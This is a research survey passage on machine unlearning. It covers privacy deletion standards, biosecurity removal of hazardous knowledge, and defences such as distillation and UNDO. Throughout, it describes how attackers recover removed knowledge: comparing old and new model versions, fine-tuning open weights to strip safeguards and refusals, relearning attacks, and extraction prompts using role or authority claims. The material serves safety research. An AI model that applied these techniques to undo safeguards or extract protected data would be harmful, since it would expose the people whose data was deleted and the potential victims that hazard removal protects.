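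Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, object that "leave no trace" rules out many ordinary services. Someone who writes on a public bulletin board wants other people to read her posts, but once they have, deleting the posts can't make it as if she had never written them. A bulletin board would therefore fail the standard even if it erased posts perfectly, and so would a public telephone directory.

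Their alternative is "deletion-as-control", which lets a company use a person's data freely until she asks for deletion. After that, her data may influence the company's records and behaviour only through effects they have already had on other people. If Alice deletes a post that Bob has copied into one of his own, the company must delete hers but can keep his.

Cohen and colleagues take all the messages that other people sent to the company in the real world and replay them to a company that never dealt with Alice. The real company's records after deleting her data must be ones that this replay could plausibly have produced. This means it must be possible to choose substitute random numbers for the company so that the replay leads to the same records with probability at least 1 − δ. The substitutes must also be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from ordinary random numbers, which rules out explaining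 the records by a very unlikely coincidence. Bob's copy passes because his message is part of the replay, which has nothing to explain Alice's original post.

Both definitions allow a company that trained a model with differential privacy and then deleted the training data to ignore later deletion requests. By contrast, the usual definitions of unlearning require a company to update any useful model once enough people ask for deletion.

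Deletion-as-control seems closer to Article 17, which recognises that a company may already have made data public and requires it to take reasonable steps afterwards. But it would do little for the job applicant, who wants her diagnosis kept secret throughout. Both accounts are based on a comparison with a world where the company did not have the person's data, and neither measures how much work it would take to recover the data. They therefore support indistinguishability as the goal for privacy, but disagree about whether it has to cover what the company released before the deletion.

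### When someone has kept the earlier model

Anyone who compares last year's staff directory with this year's can find out who left, although this year's directory does not mention those people. Something similar can happen with models, even if the developer retrains from scratch without the deleted text. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker with the models from before and after a deletion can recover more of the deleted text than the earlier model alone would reveal.

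The experiment used two language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B, fine-tuned on a dataset. Fresh copies fine-tuned on the same data, minus a 10% forget set, served as the exact retrained models. The attacker knew the beginning of each deleted passage, usually the first half, and had to produce the rest. The table gives the share of deleted passages that the attacker recovered word for word. The biology texts were harmless general papers from WMDP's retain set.

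| Deleted text | Model | Retrained model only | Original model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| BBC news | Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU authors | Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| General biology | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| General biology | Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

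Wu and colleagues also invented 1,000 medical records and considered an attacker who knew a few details about a patient, such as her name, date of birth and the date of a visit. The attacker could recover 14% of the deleted records exactly from the original model alone, 21% from both models together, and none from the retrained model alone.

Adding unrelated text during retraining, up to ten times as much as had been deleted, reduced the recovery rate only slightly. Random noise during retraining was a better defence, and with enough of it the attacker did about as well as with the original model alone. But at that noise level, the model was hardly better on the text it was supposed to keep than one that had never been fine-tuned on it. The size of the forget set made little difference, so a company probably could not protect people by waiting and deleting many people's data at once.

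Retraining can still meet its own goal despite these figures, because someone who has only the retrained model recovers almost nothing. Much of the leak comes from the original model, which was already available. In the Llama2-7B test on news, deletion raised the recovery rate by about 5 percentage points, from 38%. The models were also trained on small datasets for two or three passes, so the rates are weak evidence about a web page that appeared once in a much larger model's pretraining. The abstract of the NeurIPS conference version, *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, describes the problem as one that arises when users have access to both models' next-token scores.

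Still, people often have that access. Users of open-weight models routinely keep old versions, and if a closed service reveals token probabilities, an attacker could have saved the relevant ones before the deletion. In these cases, someone who asks for their data to be deleted may end up more exposed than if they had not asked, because others can use the new model to interpret the old one. This particular attack does not work against a service that has only ever returned text.

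The (ε, δ) definition does not rule out this attack. Deletion-as-control would also seem to allow it, since the company released the earlier model before her request. "Leave no trace" rules it out because it covers everything third parties have received from the company. A company with an open-weight model could satisfy that definition only if the first release already depended very little on any one person's data. A privacy regulator could also take the problem into account, since the Board's anonymity test considers extra information an attacker might have, which arguably includes an old copy of the model.

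### What retraining does not control

Bogen and colleagues object more generally that removing data from a model's training set does not determine what the model can output. A model that has learned what telephone numbers look like can still produce a particular number after a company has removed every document that contained it. If a user supplies her address and some demographic details, the model might also combine them with what it learned about similar people and infer a health condition that she has never disclosed.

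CommonCanvas is an image-generation model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, so its training data contain no unlicensed copies of Disney's artwork. It still draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse when asked, apparently because the data include people's own photographs of the character from places like Disney World.

Retraining also requires someone to decide what to leave out. If a man asks a company to delete the pictures of him, the company must decide whether to remove only those in which he appears alone, or also family photographs and street scenes where he is in the background. Indistinguishability from a retrained model can't settle this, because the retrained model depends on the answer. If a few copies of the woman's address are missed, the unlearned model and the retrained model could be indistinguishable and both still output it.

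The criticism is correct, but its importance for privacy depends on the example. Suppose seven digits of a telephone number are effectively random. A model that has never seen them has about one chance in ten million of guessing them all, and a user who got the right number would have no reason to believe it. Removing every copy of the number therefore gives the person nearly all the protection they could want. The medical inference is more serious because it could be accurate and believable. But deleting her data cannot prevent it, because the model would make the same inference if the company had never held the data.

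Whether that is acceptable depends on the reason for the request. Bogen and colleagues suggest that if the complaint is that a company used a person's data without her consent, removing it may be enough, even if the model can still infer things about her from data that other people agreed to share. If she wants nobody to learn about her illness, the company would also need to restrict what the model outputs about her. But a filter that blocks her details may have to store them to recognise them. California's privacy regulators treat inferred information as personal information when a company uses it to build a profile of someone.

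Indistinguishability protects a person from the consequences of a company's use of her data, which is the main purpose of a deletion request. But a model can still be used to infer things about her from other people's data.

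## What biosecurity asks for

Developers remove knowledge of dangerous pathogens from a model to protect potential victims of an attack. Those people are in danger if the model helps someone who wants to cause mass casualties, whichever documents it was trained on.

How much a model's help matters depends on what the attacker could do without it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2025 paper by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, quotes the company's threshold. A model counts as high-risk in biology if it gives novices meaningful "counterfactual uplift" (help they would not otherwise have had) towards creating a known biological threat. Anthropic gave a similar reason for the extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4, saying it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help people who have a basic scientific or technical background.

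Many experts also worry mainly about unskilled attackers. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Of these, 70% said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The experts thought the main threat was that AI lowers the barrier for less-skilled people and states. But the misuse that Anthropic has found involved more capable people. In September 2026 it disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It took these as evidence that state actors of concern do such research and routinely evade its access controls, but not as evidence that its models had brought an attack close. A test of whether hazardous knowledge has been removed therefore has to specify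 the attacker.

### Recoverable capability within a budget

Let M be a model and let H be a score on some test of hazardous capability. An attack a turns M into a(M), perhaps through a clever prompt, further training or both. The budget B has three parts: the data an attacker can collect, the computing power they can pay for, and their skill. The quantity that matters for biosecurity is:

R(M, B) = the highest H(a(M)) over all attacks a that cost no more than B

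The formula takes the highest score rather than the average because an attacker needs only one method that works. Researchers who try ten attacks have therefore found only a lower bound on R, since an eleventh might score higher.

Suppose one model scores 26% on a four-choice test of hazardous knowledge as released, but 60% after a competent programmer trains it for a week. Another scores 40% as released and 42% after the same week of training. The first model is more dangerous to publish, even though it looks safer to someone who only asks it questions.

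Wallace and colleagues estimated something close to R before OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and more than a million dollars' worth of computing, and who could collect specialised data but couldn't train such a model from scratch. The released model scored zero on one written biology test because it refused to answer. After further training it stopped refusing and scored above the human experts, although it fell well short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The experiment doesn't test unlearning, because OpenAI had trained the model to refuse rather than removing its knowledge of the subject, but it does show that a released model's score may reveal little about R.

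The limit on the attacker's budget is essential. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". An attacker with an unlimited budget could also train a new model instead of using the developer's.

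Uplift is R minus the best score the same attacker could reach without M, using books, search engines and other models. In the tests that an outside biosecurity group helped run, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model already available. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk. They had not fine-tuned the rival models, so the true difference may have been even smaller.

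Removing hazardous knowledge from a model gives little protection if attackers can download another model that has it. The International AI Safety Report (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so removal may be most useful in a model that is ahead of everything already available to download.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already judged removal by the accuracy the best attack recovers. They split the unwanted facts at random into two groups, let the attacker train the model on one group, and then tested the model on the other. The facts must be unrelated enough that learning one group doesn't help in guessing the other. If the model then correctly answers questions about the second group, the attacker can't have taught it those answers, so the weights must still have held them.

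Deeb and Roger's method separates knowledge that the developer hid from knowledge that the attacker put in. They distrust relearning speed as a measure, partly because some unlearning methods make fine-tuning slower or harder without removing anything. For biosecurity, however, that difficulty is useful if overcoming it really would exceed the attacker's budget, because the attack then fails even though the knowledge is still in the model.

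### Three levels of access

The attacks available depend on how people can use the model.

| Access | What an attacker can do | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Questions through a service | Send any prompt, including jailbreaks and long documents | Filter requests and replies, check who its customers are, close accounts, withdraw the model |
| Fine-tuning through a service | Send any prompt and train the model on uploaded examples | Use the same controls, inspect the examples, repeat the removal after training |
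| Open weights | Send any prompt, train on anything, read the activations, edit any weight | Nothing about copies that people have already downloaded |

Each row keeps the previous row's attacks and adds more, so for the same model and budget, R stays the same or rises from one row to the next. The company's controls also weaken. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss in the same way. Casper and colleagues report that people download the larger version of gpt-oss more than 3 million times a month.

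Even the first row is not safe. The International AI Safety Report found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. Fine-tuning services are also vulnerable, and several of the tampering experiments that Casper and colleagues cite used them.

Open weights also reduce the skill an attacker needs. Someone with the expertise to undo a removal can do it once and publish the result, and a novice then only has to download it. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A removal from an open-weight model therefore has to withstand the most skilled person who might share their work, even if the developer mainly worries about novices.

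### Why membership inference does not measure this harm

Deeb and Roger say that membership inference is not the relevant test for preventing misuse. A chemist who never quotes a textbook may give no clue about which ones he studied and still know chemistry.

Triantafillou and colleagues explain how a membership test can mislead a developer. After the developer unlearns a sample of papers on a dangerous subject, the test may find no sign that the model ever saw them. But the model may still know the subject from other papers, and the same test might detect that it saw those.

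A failed membership test, like NPO's on the BBC articles, can be just as misleading. It gives no information about R, because a removal can leave obvious traces in a model whether or not an attacker could reverse it.

### A subject is more than a list of documents

Triantafillou and colleagues propose two definitions that differ in only one place. Let D be the training data, S the forget set, and S_full every example in D that represents the unwanted subject or behaviour.

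- Untraining produces a model indistinguishable from one trained on D without S.
- Unlearning produces a model indistinguishable from one trained on D without S_full.

They illustrate this with a model that classifies shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still gets circles right because many other circles remain in the data, but it gets the forgotten star wrong because the data contained few stars. After unlearning "being a circle or a star", it gets every circle and star wrong.

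The same thing can happen with documents. Suppose 1,000 documents in the training data are about beekeeping, and 300 of them explain what a queen excluder is for. The forget set contains 50 of the 1,000, including 15 of those 300. A model retrained without the forget set is still trained on 285 explanations, so it will probably answer a question about queen excluders as well as the original does. If so, untraining doesn't require the developer to change the model's answer. To unlearn beekeeping, the developer would have to match a model trained on none of the 1,000 documents.

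Suppose that one document in the forget set is the only record of how much honey a farm produced in 1987. A model retrained without the forget set could not know the figure, so untraining has to remove it. Most privacy cases are like this, but much of what a model knows about a science is more like the queen excluder, which a retrained model could still know about.

Triantafillou and colleagues keep indistinguishability as the goal for both problems and change only what the retrained model must lack. If a developer achieved their version of unlearning at the level of weights, with a small ε and δ, the removal would be durable, as derived earlier.

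Their definition is still stricter than biosecurity requires, because it also rules out a model that is much harder to teach the subject than one that never learned it.

A sample also does not determine the subject, since fifty documents on beekeeping could equally represent insects or farming. Some abilities have no natural set of examples to leave out, and Triantafillou and colleagues exclude these from their definition. Their example is detecting edges in pictures, which a model can learn from almost any picture. Hazardous biology probably includes both kinds of knowledge. Facts about a particular organism come from papers that someone could list, but the ability to plan an experiment or work out why one failed comes from all of biology and beyond.

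### When the developer has found only part of the data

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer knows about only some of the data to be removed. They put a small white patch on 500 of the 50,000 training images in a standard collection and gave all 500 the same label. A model trained on these images learned to give that label to any image with the patch. The researchers then tried to repair the model as if they had found only some of the altered images.

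Retraining without the altered images that had been discovered brought no improvement when fewer than 80% of them had been found. About a hundred remaining altered images among nearly 50,000 were enough for the model to learn the same mistake again. An unlearning method that perfectly imitated this retrained model would not have corrected the mistake either.

Goel and colleagues call this problem corrective unlearning and conclude that retraining without the known bad data "ceases to be a gold standard" for it. They also drop the privacy requirement, because nobody needs to hide that the altered images were in the data. They judge a repair by the model's accuracy on images with the patch and on all other images. Their benchmark is the accuracy of a model retrained without any of the altered images, but the repaired model does not have to resemble that model in other ways.

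One method, selective synaptic dampening, did remove the effect of the patch when the researchers had found only 10% of the altered images. It shrinks the weights that matter much more for the images they found than for the rest of the data. It also lowered accuracy on other images by about 9 percentage points, and it failed completely when Goel and colleagues mixed up the labels of cats and dogs instead of adding a patch.

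Their explanation is that the patch depended heavily on a few weights, while the confusion between cats and dogs was spread over many. Knowledge of a science is presumably spread out too, so the success with the patch is only weak evidence that a few hundred papers could be enough to remove a field of biology. Removing the influence of the wrong labels also made the model more accurate, whereas facts about pathogens are true and connected to much useful knowledge, which should make them harder to remove cleanly. The retraining result still applies, because it depends only on the remaining data being enough to teach the unwanted content.

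### Whether removing a hazard counts as unlearning

Yoon and colleagues would call the removal of hazardous knowledge something other than unlearning, such as suppression or alignment, because someone has to decide where the hazard begins. Unlearning, in their sense, starts from an exact list of data to delete. If a model is to forget how to make bombs, someone must decide whether it should withhold only step-by-step instructions or general chemistry as well. This can't be determined from the training data, so they regard the aim as a matter of policy.

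They also consider whether it is enough for a model not to answer. They say it often is, but that indistinguishability "is necessary" if the forgetting must be "robust to benign post-processing", such as ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who wants to publish a model without pathogen knowledge needs at least this much robustness.

These two claims may not be compatible. Indistinguishability means that the unlearned model resembles one retrained without a particular forget set, so someone has to choose that set before there is a model to compare it with. But if the aim is a policy, no forget set defines it.

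The claims fit if the developer turns the policy into a list by deciding what the subject covers and then identifying every training document about it. That list is S_full, and the resulting standard is what Triantafillou and colleagues call unlearning. The two papers would then disagree mainly about terminology. The claims do not fit if the developer has only a sample of the documents. Yoon and colleagues accept that a retrained model may still answer from data that nobody removed. An unlearned model that matched that model would therefore keep the hazardous knowledge, and later training would have no forgetting to undo.

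Calling indistinguishability necessary for robustness is also too strong. A model that is much harder to teach hazardous content than one retrained without it withstands later training better, even though the two are easy to tell apart. Robustness requires only that later training not restore the content more easily than it would teach it to a model that never had it. Indistinguishability of outputs, which Yoon and colleagues also allow as a measure of closeness, does not ensure even that.

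One of the tests they recommend is closer to what biosecurity needs. If benign fine-tuning restores the forgotten content in the unlearned model but not in the retrained model, they conclude that the data's influence was still latent in the unlearned model's weights. A model that was harder to teach than the retrained one would pass this test.

### Guarantees about outputs

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, want unlearning research to stop aiming at indistinguishability and to certify what a model produces. The developer chooses a test of whether an output is good enough, and then guarantees two rates:

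- on material the model should keep, its output passes at least 1 − α of the time
- on material it should lose, its output fails at least β of the time

With β = 0.99, for instance, the model would give away the unwanted content in at most 1% of its answers.

One of their arguments is that models with similar weights can behave very differently. They flipped the signs of some first-layer weights in five image classifiers, which changed the weights by no more than 2% but lowered accuracy by between 12 and 82 percentage points. This is a good objection to measuring the distance between two sets of weights, but it does not apply to the (ε, δ) definition, under which indistinguishable weights imply indistinguishable answers.

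The argument about retrained models is better. In one experiment, retraining an image classifier without certain images reduced its accuracy on them from 84% to 33%. A standard procedure was then used to produce lists of plausible labels, long enough to include the right one about 95% of the time. For the removed images, the lists still included the right label almost as often as before. So even a retrained model can keep enough information to help someone willing to check several candidates.

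For biosecurity, a guaranteed rate is still the wrong kind of limit, because it averages over requests like those in the test, while R concerns the best request an attacker can find. Even without clever prompts, an attacker who made 500 independent attempts against a 1% leak rate would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial requests can break the guarantee's assumptions, but think statistical methods for shifting data can manage the problem. They leave attacks on the weights to a separate line of research, which they consider equally necessary. Their proposal could therefore help a company that only lets users query its model and limits the number of attempts, but it offers no protection once the weights are public.

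### Hazardous knowledge rebuilt from harmless parts

Even a complete list of hazardous documents might not be enough. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge. A model might work out a deleted method of attacking computers from basic programming, or a deleted chemical process from ordinary chemistry. The researchers expect unlearning to work best for privacy, where a developer can identify the data to remove, and to be only one part of any approach to safety.

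A developer cannot solve this by removing the harmless parts as well, because much of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both good and bad uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to protect people from. Removing dual-use knowledge could also make a model less safe in other ways. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws may fail to notice and avoid them.

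The argument that models can rebuild removed knowledge relies on examples, without a measurement of how often this happens. The rate must depend on the content. A model with good reasoning may recover a conclusion that follows from textbook principles, but it can't deduce the result of a measurement that someone had to make in a laboratory. The argument becomes more worrying as models get better at reasoning.

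If Barez and colleagues are right, R may be high even for a model that never saw a hazardous document, and an attacker can also put such documents in the prompt. A developer could then make recovery as hard as teaching the subject to a model that never had it, and still release a dangerous model. The developer would therefore need an absolute limit on R for the attackers it is worried about, as well as a comparison with a retrained model.

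### Common ground

These researchers disagree about what to call the problem and whether a retrained model should set the standard. Triantafillou and colleagues want to match a model that never saw the subject, Goel and colleagues want to match only that model's accuracy, and Alkhatib and colleagues would not use a retrained model as the standard. But none of them would accept a model as safe because it matches one retrained without a sample of the hazardous documents. Most of them also want evidence from outside the forget set. Goel and colleagues test repaired models on new images with the patch, and Yoon and colleagues ask for new tasks that need the same skill as the deleted data. Deeb and Roger question the model about facts the attacker didn't supply, while Barez and colleagues ask whether the remaining knowledge can be combined to replace what was removed.

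## Why matching a retrained model's outputs can leave the knowledge in place

An unlearned model can give the same answers as a retrained one, even on the removed material, and still retain knowledge of it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed this with models small enough to retrain from scratch.

### The output-matching experiment

The removed skill was Korean. The researchers trained a language model with about 100 million weights on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. They also trained a model of the same size only on the English, which gave them a true retrained model.

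They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages. At each point in a text, both models give a probability to every token that could come next. The training reduced the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between these probabilities:

KL = sum over all tokens of p_retrained × log(p_retrained ÷ p_copy)

The divergence is zero only if the copy gives every token the same probability as the retrained model does. If the retrained model gave two tokens 50% each and the copy gave them 90% and 10%, the divergence would be about 0.51. By the end of training, the divergence was close to zero, so the bilingual model predicted Korean about as badly as a model that had never been trained on it.

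For comparison, the researchers also trained a model with random weights to copy the same outputs. Its divergence came close to zero too. Three models now behaved almost identically: the English-only model, a copy made from a model that had learned Korean, and a copy made from random weights.

Finally, they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean the bilingual model had originally seen. They repeated the training with ten learning rates (which set how far the weights move at each step) and measured the models' loss on unseen Korean text every five steps. At each check they used the lowest of the ten losses, since an attacker would pick whichever setting worked best.

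The copy that had once known Korean recovered it quickly. The other two learned it much more slowly, at about the same speed as each other. This held at every learning rate tested, so it did not depend on the attacker happening to choose a good one.

A similar experiment used models with about 300 million weights that could do arithmetic. The researchers removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. They tested the removed skills with equations such as "36 / 9 = 4" and with short word problems. Relearning used about 2 million tokens. Again, the copy that could once multiply and divide relearned quickly, while the fresh copy and the retrained model were slower.

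The comparison with the fresh copy makes this result convincing. Both copies had the same teacher and ended with a divergence near zero, so neither the copying nor the tiny remaining difference in outputs can easily explain why one of them relearned faster. They differed in the weights they started from. This one counterexample in real language models is enough to refute the claim that equal outputs guarantee equal resistance to relearning, as the earlier example with two weights did on paper.

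The test also favored output matching, because the copy imitated a retrained model's full probabilities on the Korean text itself. Ordinary unlearning methods have no retrained model to imitate and usually end up much further from matching one.

### Why the skill survives

Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, offers an explanation in a personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Pretraining builds internal structure that helps a model predict many kinds of text, and the model's Korean depends on that structure rather than being stored separately. Training on outputs only has to stop the model from producing Korean. The smallest change to the weights that does this will usually disconnect the structure without dismantling it. When an attacker trains the model on Korean again, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to reconnect the structure, so the model relearns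 Korean much more easily than if the structure were gone.

Some evidence from models' activations fits this account. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* compared activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. After a single removal request, a model's activations were largely unchanged, even though its scores on the removed texts had dropped. The paper also argues that a small change near the end of the network, where the model turns activations into token probabilities, can distort those scores without altering the features computed earlier.

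So that they would know where the knowledge was, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays of invented people by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% of them right. Then they froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten fell to 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The first half hadn't changed, so it must still have held whatever it had learned. Training on some of the forgotten birthdays brought accuracy on the others back to 92%.

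Unlearning can certainly disconnect knowledge without destroying it, but it is less certain that it usually does. The essay states that it has no formal argument that unlearning must work this way. Lee and colleagues inferred from the speed of relearning that some structure had survived, but they did not identify the weights that held the Korean. Some of the advantage might be general, if a model that once learned two languages learns any new one faster. Training the three models on a language that none of them had seen would help to separate these explanations. Under either one, faster relearning would help an attacker who wanted to recover the Korean.

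### Forgotten images that came back without being shown

The attacker in the Korean experiment had plenty of Korean text. But in *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found that removed information can return even if the attacker has none of the removed data.

The experiments used small image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain and whose accuracy is easy to measure. The main dataset has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. The forget set was 500 pictures of aeroplanes, a tenth of that class, deliberately chosen to be unusual because even a retrained model recognises typical ones.

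A model retrained without the 500 pictures to be forgotten labelled just under half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods reduced the original model's accuracy on those pictures to about the same level, which would count as success if output accuracy were the only test. But after a little further training on only the retained pictures, the unlearned models' accuracy on the forgotten ones jumped from about 50% to nearly 100%. The same extra training did not change the retrained model's accuracy, so the retained pictures cannot have taught the missing labels, and the unlearned models must still have held them.

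This matters even to developers who face no attacker, because they might undo a removal by accident during routine training. It also matters to the woman who wants her address removed, since a model has to memorise an address much as it memorises an unusual picture. The effect was somewhat weaker when the researchers replaced the retained pictures with new ones of the same kind, so an outsider without the original training data would be at a disadvantage compared with the company that trained the model.

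The most vulnerable methods changed the model's outputs or activations but left its weights close to the original. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights, and found that methods that moved the weights further generally resisted relearning better. They also mixed the original weights with those of the retrained and unlearned models in varying proportions. Mixtures with the retrained model performed badly, while mixtures with the most vulnerable unlearned models performed well in every proportion.

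They used this observation to design new methods. One adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes the model on the retained pictures. Another rewards the model directly for moving away from its original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than the older methods. One of those older methods, TAR, was designed to make language models withstand tampering, but it gave no extra protection here. However, the most resistant models were also the least accurate on new pictures.

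How far a model's weights have moved is still only a clue to whether knowledge has been removed. Swapping two neurons within a layer, together with all their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing what the model computes or how it learns. A company therefore could not prove removal by reporting that distance.

### Copying the answers into new weights

The fresh copy in the Korean experiment suggests a remedy, because it learned to behave like the English-only model without any hidden Korean. Training one model to copy another's outputs is called distillation, and AI companies already use it to make smaller models that are cheaper to run.

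A developer who had a retrained model would not need to copy it, so Lee and colleagues asked whether an ordinary unlearned model could serve as the teacher. They tried three unlearning methods: gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set; MaxEnt, which trains the model to give all tokens equal probability on the forget set; and RMU. They then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized student. The students relearned the removed skill much more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases almost as slowly as the retrained model.

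The student processes Korean text throughout distillation but doesn't learn the language. Ordinary pretraining would train it to predict the actual next Korean token, whereas distillation trains it to match the teacher's probabilities, which by then carry hardly any information about Korean. The teacher's hidden structure doesn't affect those outputs, so matching them doesn't train the student to build a similar structure.

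The remedy depends on how good the teacher is. In the arithmetic test, the teacher made with MaxEnt scored 80% on the operations to be kept and 1.3% on those to be removed. The teacher made with RMU scored 62% and 6.8%, and its student resisted relearning less well.

Compared with retraining, distillation saves a great deal of sorting. To filter pretraining data, a developer has to decide about every document, while the unlearning step here needed labels for less than 0.01% of the data. But training a student from scratch takes about as much computing as pretraining did, so Lee and colleagues looked for something in between. Their method, called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

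damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of each old weight to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. The noise has the form that developers use to initialise a new network, so α = 1 and β = 1 give a fresh model. Most of the experiments used β = 0.1. With α = 0.6, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 would give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.212. At these settings the damage consists mostly of shrinking the weights, and the researchers found that α mattered far more than β.

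The damaged model then learns to copy the undamaged unlearned model until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the retained material, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once. More damage made the model more resistant and the repair longer. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the resistance of a retrained model with 60 to 80% of the compute used for retraining. The saving is modest, and because the researchers counted training steps, it leaves out the compute used to run the undamaged model.

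UNDO gave weaker results when Lee and colleagues applied it to hazardous knowledge in a model they had not trained themselves. They used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with roughly 2 billion weights, and tested it on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. They then tried several kinds of relearning, with different data and settings. UNDO slowed relearning compared with unlearning alone, but the average MMLU score fell by nearly 5 points. On balance, UNDO did no better than simpler methods at combining general performance with resistance to relearning.

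The researchers blame insufficient repair. In the small models, repair after damage at α = 0.6 used 20 to 35% of the pretraining data. The same share for Gemma would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, but they were limited to 300 million, or 0.015% of its pretraining data. They also had to keep the damage light, at α = 0.25. When they tried α = 0.6, the repaired model scored 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing, compared with 55% for the original. A company with more computing power and the original data might do better, but that is a prediction. The researchers also had no Gemma trained without the hazardous material, so they could not measure how close UNDO came to the standard it had met in the small models.

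### Recovery from larger models

In 2024, Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3: gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers. To simulate an attack, they then trained the model on 628 of the removed facts and tested it on 157 others. They did this with historical dates, general academic questions, invented birthdays and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Wherever unlearning had preserved the model's general performance, the attack recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy.

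The 88% recovery rate includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 64% on four-choice questions, a model that knew nothing would still score about 25%, or 39% of the original accuracy. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 56%, preserving about 80% of the original's advantage over guessing. This is still a large recovery, and the attack taught the model very little new information. When Deeb and Roger tried the same attack on a model that had never learned the invented birthdays, accuracy reached at most 31.2%.

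Siddiqui and colleagues cite several other studies from about that time, including Łucki and colleagues' *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), in which fine-tuning on seemingly harmless text also brought back unlearned knowledge. An attacker may therefore not need a collection of hazardous facts to start from.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (ICML 2026) extended the evidence to more methods and to repeated removals, using scientific abstracts, computer code and mathematics instead of hazardous material. It classified outcomes by whether performance on the retained material also collapsed and whether brief fine-tuning restored performance on the removed material. The ideal is a removal that harms nothing else and cannot be reversed.

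Most single removals were harmless but reversible. In one test, the original Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, scored 78.9% on the removed texts. Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on retained texts, lowered this to 66–71%, depending on the learning rate. One pass of fine-tuning on the removed texts then raised it to about 77%. On its own, this is weaker evidence than Deeb and Roger's, because the attacker trained on the test texts, and a model that had never seen them would also have improved.

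After many successive removals, some models performed badly on everything. Jailbreaks, worked examples in the prompt and storing the weights at lower precision all failed to bring back the removed knowledge, but fine-tuning restored both that knowledge and the models' general performance. So failing to recover knowledge through prompting is poor evidence that it has been removed, even when the model looks badly damaged. The researchers found one case of targeted forgetting that they could not reverse, which they describe as "seemingly irreversible", but a failed attack cannot rule out that another would succeed.

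Most of this work attacked the weights, but *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Massachusetts and Microsoft, used only questions. The researchers tried to remove two of TOFU's fictitious authors from a model with 3 billion weights, using four methods. Forget quality, which measures likeness to a retrained model, was between 0.77 and 0.999, so every method had succeeded by TOFU's usual standard. A second model then wrote prompts designed to extract the answers, for example by claiming authority or assigning a role, and a third judged the replies. By the third model's count, between 72.8% and 84.3% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 87.5% on the model before unlearning.

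These figures probably overstate what the models remembered. The judge counted a reply as a leak if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. One reply scored 0.739 even though it gave the wrong occupations for an author's parents (architect and journalist instead of florist and game developer). A person checked ten of the judge's verdicts and found seven correct. Some correct answers were also easy to guess. In the paper's main example, the answer is that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A retrained model might well have guessed this too, but the reported attacks include no retrained model for comparison.

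Other replies are harder to explain as guesses. One model, unlearned with NPO, reproduced a whole sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his writing. Nobody could guess that wording, so at least this text was still in the model. The finding is therefore a sound warning about forget quality, though the percentages are a poor measure of how much survived unlearning.

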